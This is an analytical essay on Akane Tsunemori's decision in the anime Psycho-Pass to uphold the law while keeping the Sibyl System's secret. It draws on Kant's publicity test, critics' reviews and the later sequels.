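Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). A principle is unjust to the people it affects if announcing it would make them all resist and so defeat its purpose. The test allows a public rule to be applied in secret. For example, police can announce that they use undercover officers without naming them.

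Sibyl's principle would be roughly that people whose crimes the scanners can't detect should judge everyone else. Sibyl has never announced this principle, and it killed Kagari to keep it secret. Both Sibyl and its enemies expect the public would reject it. By Kant's test, Sibyl's rule is unjust, even if every reading it has taken was accurate.

In episode 22, as Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Perfect World* quotes it, Sibyl answers that secrecy is a "simple, short-term strategy" and undesirable in the long run. It tells Tsunemori that it plans to reveal itself once it can create conditions in which every citizen would still accept its rule. This argument has some merit, since governments seal some records for decades for weaker reasons. The helmet riots nearly wrecked the country, and a sudden revelation might kill a great many people.

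Those records usually have a release date, or someone outside the government can request them. After more than fifty years, Sibyl has offered no date, and it alone will decide when the public is ready. Siddiqui borrows the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea of a permanent state of exception and notes that Sibyl always places its just society in the future, since it would lose its excuse if that society arrived.

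The plan is also flawed because Sibyl would work on people until they accept it, rather than become something they could accept. It already controls their jobs, their medicine and much of what they can read. Kant warned that passing his test does not prove a policy just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. Sibyl could publish the truth about itself once nobody was left who would object, and it would have no better right to rule than before. To learn how to bring people to that point, it wants to study Tsunemori, who knows what it is and has not tried to destroy it.

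## Akane's choice to uphold the law and wait

Sibyl tells Tsunemori the truth in episode 20 because it wants her to take Makishima alive before Kogami, who has left the police, can kill him. In the subtitles that Angry Anime Bitches quotes, Sibyl asks whether she wishes "for a world without the Sibyl System". Tsunemori is disgusted but can't say yes.

Tsunemori is useful to Sibyl because she accepts that the country needs it but not that anything justifies it, so she can know the truth and go on working. Someone who thought Sibyl unnecessary would try to expose it, and someone who believed in its justice might break down on learning the truth. Her Psycho-Pass is also unusually stable, while most people who knew Sibyl's secret would probably set off a scanner eventually. In episode 13 she relived Yuki's murder so that the police could extract a picture of Makishima from her memory, and her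 reading never became dangerous.

Tsunemori decides during three imagined conversations. *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass* (Sanchez, 2018) compares them with the scenes they rework. Kagari, who spent most of his life in isolation, once snapped at her that she could have become anything. She now answers that having to choose causes great anxiety but may also be a happy thing. She tells Makishima that he is wrong to judge the value of a happiness he has never felt. When Yuki asks whether her own happiness was real, Tsunemori replies that Yuki could have kept looking for the answer, as anyone can while they are alive.

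Animetics' *First Reactions* criticizes the scene for reducing its characters to caricatures for the sake of a debate. The criticism is fair for Yuki, whom viewers hardly know, but her part best explains Tsunemori's decision. Tsunemori wants people to stay alive first, and to work out afterwards whether life under Sibyl is worth having.

### The bargain and how it failed

Later in episode 20, Tsunemori gets Sibyl to withdraw its order to execute Kogami, on condition that she captures Makishima alive. Sibyl expects her to keep quiet to protect herself and spare the country the chaos, but it doesn't make her silence a condition. Sibyl also concedes very little. The Angry Anime Bitches reviewer points out that Sibyl was after Kogami because he might kill Makishima, so it would have much less reason to want Kogami dead once Tsunemori had Makishima in custody.

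She nearly succeeds. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki, in episode 22 Kogami has already slashed Makishima across the chest when she breaks up their fight. She swaps her Dominator for Kogami's revolver and warns him that she will shoot him in the leg if he tries to kill Makishima. Makishima escapes in a truck, but Tsunemori clings to the back and shoots out a tyre. The crash injures them both. Makishima picks up the revolver and tries to shoot her, but it is empty, and he walks off. Kogami arrives, moves her somewhere safe, reloads the revolver and follows him up a hill. Makishima kneels there and waits, and Kogami shoots him dead.

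Akane has lost both halves of the bargain, and her own shot at the tyre gave Kogami his chance. He leaves Japan by ship. She returns to Sibyl, which tells her that it has lowered its assessment of her abilities but still considers her exceptionally valuable. She replies that nothing demeans the law more than creating and running one that is unworthy of protection. Then she tells Sibyl that "someone will come to this room to turn off the power". Sanchez quotes the line with "someday" in it, but the translations agree in meaning. Sibyl asks her, without any threat, to keep fighting so that it can evolve.

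Two months later, Akane is the senior Inspector and meets a newcomer, Mika Shimotsuki, at a crime scene. Ginoza, whose Crime Coefficient has reached 140, now works under Akane as an Enforcer. In the first episode, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes, he cautioned her against befriending Enforcers. Akane tells Shimotsuki to be careful of them but also to trust them, which is a small improvement and the only one shown before the season ends.

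### Her reasons

Tsunemori never gives all her reasons in one speech, but what she says in the last three episodes adds up to an argument:

1. If Sibyl stopped now, society would collapse.
2. The law is people's accumulated wish to live rightly, and Sibyl merely administers it.
3. She can therefore owe loyalty to the law while despising Sibyl.
4. Ending Sibyl is up to the people who live under it, and no one person should do it for them.

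Akane bases her belief that society would collapse without Sibyl on the helmet riots of episodes 14 and 15, which broke out while Sibyl was still running and only some criminals could evade its scanners. Animetics notes the irony that Makishima organised the riots that convinced her she needed Sibyl.

The riots are good evidence against switching Sibyl off overnight, but much weaker evidence against winding it down over twenty years, with warning and a replacement. Sibyl also caused much of the helplessness that makes it necessary. Sanchez mentions the drones in cute holographic costumes that keep the public away from crime scenes, and argues that people so sheltered never learn to be resilient. Sibyl deserves no credit for creating this dependence, but the people who depend on it would still get hurt if it were shut down.

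Akane explains her idea of law in episode 22, when Kogami asks why she obeys a law that can neither judge a criminal nor protect people. "The law doesn't protect people," she says. "People protect the law." Siddiqui, Sanchez and Psycho-Pass Wiki all give the line in these words, though they may well be copying the same subtitles. She goes on to say that the law consists of the feelings of people who have always hated evil and looked for a right way to live, not of the provisions or the system. Anger and hatred, she says, can easily break those feelings down. The blog Anime Rants takes her to mean the combined will of everyone, past and present, who has wanted a just society.

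Siddiqui observes that Sibyl's law also depends, in one sense, on people's feelings, since the scan measures them. But Sibyl acts on those feelings without people having to do anything, whereas Tsunemori thinks that people sustain the law by their own efforts.

If the law isn't the provisions, as Akane says, it is hard to see why upholding it should require her to follow Sibyl's provisions, and Kogami can say that he hates evil as much as anyone. Her best answer is her remark about anger and hatred. She has just watched crowds take revenge and call it justice, and a man who kills out of hatred makes the next such killing easier, even if he has picked the right target. This gives her a reason to stop Kogami that doesn't depend on Sibyl's authority, but no reason to help Sibyl lock up latent criminals who have done nothing.

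Kogami answers that Sibyl would probably disappear if everyone came to feel as Akane does. This helps explain why she leaves it to other people to end the system. Sibyl makes judgments that citizens have stopped making, and if one person destroyed it, citizens would not suddenly be better at making those judgments.

### What Kogami and Makishima can say for themselves

In episode 18 Kogami leaves Tsunemori a letter saying that he can stop Makishima only by acting outside the law. He has a strong case. Tsunemori had already arrested Makishima at Nona Tower, but he escaped from custody. Since then Makishima had murdered a professor for the secrets of the country's food supply, and the Enforcer Masaoka had died saving his son, Ginoza, from Makishima.

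A second arrest would not have led to a trial either. Sibyl wanted Makishima's brain and had told Tsunemori so. She was risking her life to deliver a murderer to people who meant to make him one of the country's judges. Kogami prevented this by shooting Makishima dead, and had to flee the country as a result.

However, Kogami shot a badly wounded man on his knees, and nobody else had any say in it. Angry Anime Bitches' *Psycho-Pass Episode 22 [Final]* (2013) says there is a hint that Kogami could become the next Makishima. In the official pamphlet for the 2015 film, Urobuchi said that Kogami lacks Makishima's broad view of things and is "just a loser", whereas Fukami said that Kogami "just loves justice". Tsunemori is right to fear a country full of Kogamis, but she had no better plan for Makishima, because arresting him would have served the law in name only.

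Makishima's best argument is that Choe's footage would have shown the public the truth, something Tsunemori never tries to do. He could add that people learn to choose only by choosing, and that Sibyl will never let them practice. His last plan is to attack hyper-oats, the engineered crop that feeds the country, by altering the virus that protects it from pests so that the virus kills the oats instead. Saiga and Kogami work out that the resulting shortage might force Japan to open its borders.

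Makishima's plan would also starve people who had no say in it, for a freedom they hadn't asked for, and there is little sign that it would work. Reviewing the first helmet episode, Lost in Anime's reviewer doubted that any amount of savagery from a wolf could turn sheep into something else, and the riots that followed produced revenge but no self-government. Aparisi-França adds that Makishima enjoys control too much for a supposed anarchist and likes to play "the Old Testament God".

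Sanchez analyzes Sibyl, Makishima and Tsunemori using utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most overall welfare. Sibyl applies this view to itself and claims its members' services to society have balanced out their crimes. Makishima hates a society that has made everyone replaceable, but he uses and discards people without hesitation. Tsunemori first weighs "impartial beneficence" (equal concern for everyone's good) against "instrumental harm" (hurting some people to benefit others). Sanchez thinks she ends up believing in natural rights, which no government can take away, and resolves above all not to kill.

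This describes her own conduct well, since she holds herself to a rule about rights. But she lets Sibyl go on violating other people's rights for a utilitarian reason, which is the number of people its collapse would hurt.

### Objections to her silence

Akane predicts that someone will come to the room and cut the power, but nobody can do that without learning that the room exists, and she is helping to hide it. Sibyl's policy already fails Kant's publicity test, and her silence helps the policy continue.

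She can reply that the public needs alternatives to Sibyl before it learns the truth. If people found out tomorrow, they would have to choose between Sibyl and riots, but they could act on the truth if they first had courts, and police who could judge without the gun. Sibyl also plans to reveal itself, but only once the public will accept it, whereas Tsunemori is waiting until the public no longer needs it. Neither has set a date, and at the end of the first season Tsunemori has no visible plan. She could also die on any shift before revealing the secret.

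Akane isn't free to speak. Sibyl lets her live because it expects her to keep quiet, and she knows what happened to Kagari. This danger excuses a good deal, though she doesn't use it to justify her choice.

Another worry is that Tsunemori makes Sibyl stronger. Siddiqui compares its habit of adapting to its critics with "recuperation", in which powerful institutions survive by absorbing their opponents' ideas. Sanchez finds the same thing in the final scene, where Sibyl seems to revel in Tsunemori's anger and treats her inner conflict as a step in its own evolution. Each fault she corrects may well prolong its rule. But the kidnapped woman in the first episode is alive because Tsunemori, working inside the system as an Inspector, stopped to talk to her. Her rescue makes it hard to justify leaving Sibyl crueller in the hope that it would fall sooner.

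Tsunemori's bargain for Kogami looks like favouritism. She had something Sibyl wanted, perhaps for the only time, and she used it to help a friend while thousands of strangers sat in cells. Animetics at first thought a pardon for Kogami would be a small return for her help. In her defence, she could at least have checked whether Sibyl kept that promise. She could not have enforced a promise about the treatment of latent criminals, and Sibyl would have stayed in power whatever it promised. Still, nothing in the accounts of the scene suggests that she asked for such a promise.

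Waiting is also easier for Akane than for most people. Sanchez argues that when Akane protects society's happiness, she protects the comfortable life she has always known, not the freedom of latent criminals or the lives of the homeless people in the city's abandoned buildings. Akane might answer that a collapse would hurt them too, but they would probably want a say in the decision, and she has no good reply to that.

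The reviewer at Lost in Anime objects to the ending. In his view, Kogami and Makishima at least make choices, while Tsunemori is "kicking the problem to the curb" until someone else solves it. He blames Urobuchi, who he thinks raises good questions but avoids answering them. He also calls Tsunemori's line about people protecting the law pompous. Some readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that she had seen how far society would fall without Sibyl and had chosen to change it from the inside. Another suggested that Urobuchi may think there is no ready-made answer.

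The readers are right that Akane makes a choice, since she rejects two available courses of action, gives her reasons and accepts the consequences. But the season doesn't show how waiting is supposed to lead to anything, as the reviewer says. Urobuchi later said that she had become one of the strongest characters he had created, because of how she develops when she clashes with Makishima. This praise doesn't show whether he thinks her policy would work. One commenter wished for a closing scene set years or decades later, with Sibyl either winning her over or crumbling, and the sequels partly supply one.

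### Her choice in the later stories

The second season, by Ubukata and Kumagai, tests Akane's rule against killing. In the finale she faces Sakuya Togane, who murdered her grandmother. She subdues him before Kamui can shoot him and, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki, says she is still determined to protect the law despite everyone she has lost.

The 2015 film is better evidence of where Urobuchi thought her choice might lead, since he wrote it with Fukami. The Southeast Asia Union, a federation in civil war, has begun to import Sibyl's technology and fits latent criminals with collars that can poison them. Tsunemori goes there to look for Kogami and discovers that its leader, Chairman Han, is now an android that Sibyl operates. Sibyl admits that it engineered the crisis so that the country would need it. Tsunemori demands that Han resign and hold a free election, and Sibyl agrees. After the credits,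 Kogami hears on the radio that Han is winning the election.

Eisenbeis, in *Psycho-Pass 3 Episode 7*, counts this as a success because she made Sibyl let people decide whether to join it. Sanchez thinks Sibyl used democracy to validate its own agenda, which seems closer to the truth. Tsunemori has won the people a vote, but she knows, and they don't, that Han is a machine controlled by Sibyl. They need that fact more than any other to use their vote. The film shows that Sibyl will give way to her arguments, but that this can be worth little while she keeps its secret.

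By the time of *Psycho-Pass Providence* (2023), Akane is running out of patience. The government is considering abolishing the Ministry of Justice and leaving moral judgment to Sibyl. Sibyl also offers a gang of rogue soldiers their own state in return for help expanding abroad. She still believes it would be irresponsible to destroy Sibyl with nothing to replace it, as Eisenbeis explains in *Psycho-Pass Providence*. But Sibyl has covered up every earlier failure of its scans, so she arranges one that it can't hide. At the ceremony for her own promotion, she shoots Kasei, and her Crime Coefficient stays low.

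After Tsunemori shoots Kasei, the head of the police, her Crime Coefficient still indicates that she is no danger to anyone. Either the shooting was acceptable, or a good reading is not enough and somebody other than Sibyl has to judge what she did. Makishima exposed the same flaw when he murdered Yuki and his own reading stayed low. Kasei's body is replaceable, but a member of Sibyl is usually operating it, so Tsunemori may have broken her rule against killing.

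The shooting explains why Akane is in prison in the third season (2019), which Ubukata, Fukami and Ryo Yoshigami wrote before the film gave the reason. Eisenbeis thought at the time that Sibyl wanted to replace her with Arata Shindo, the asymptomatic Inspector. Shindo could look for its flaws as she did, but he would probably end up as one of its brains. Akane goes free in *First Inspector* (2020).

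The plans to extend Sibyl's authority go on hold after the shooting. Eisenbeis thinks her plan worked, because news programmes are still discussing her years later, but he notes that she spent those years in prison without a formal trial. In his review of the third season, he had written that trials no longer exist and that Sibyl uses a woman's Psycho-Pass to decide what happens to her after she has killed a man. If so, Tsunemori kept the public discussing the question of law but did not get a court to rule on it. She had stopped waiting for someone else to act, but the public still did not know what was in the basement.
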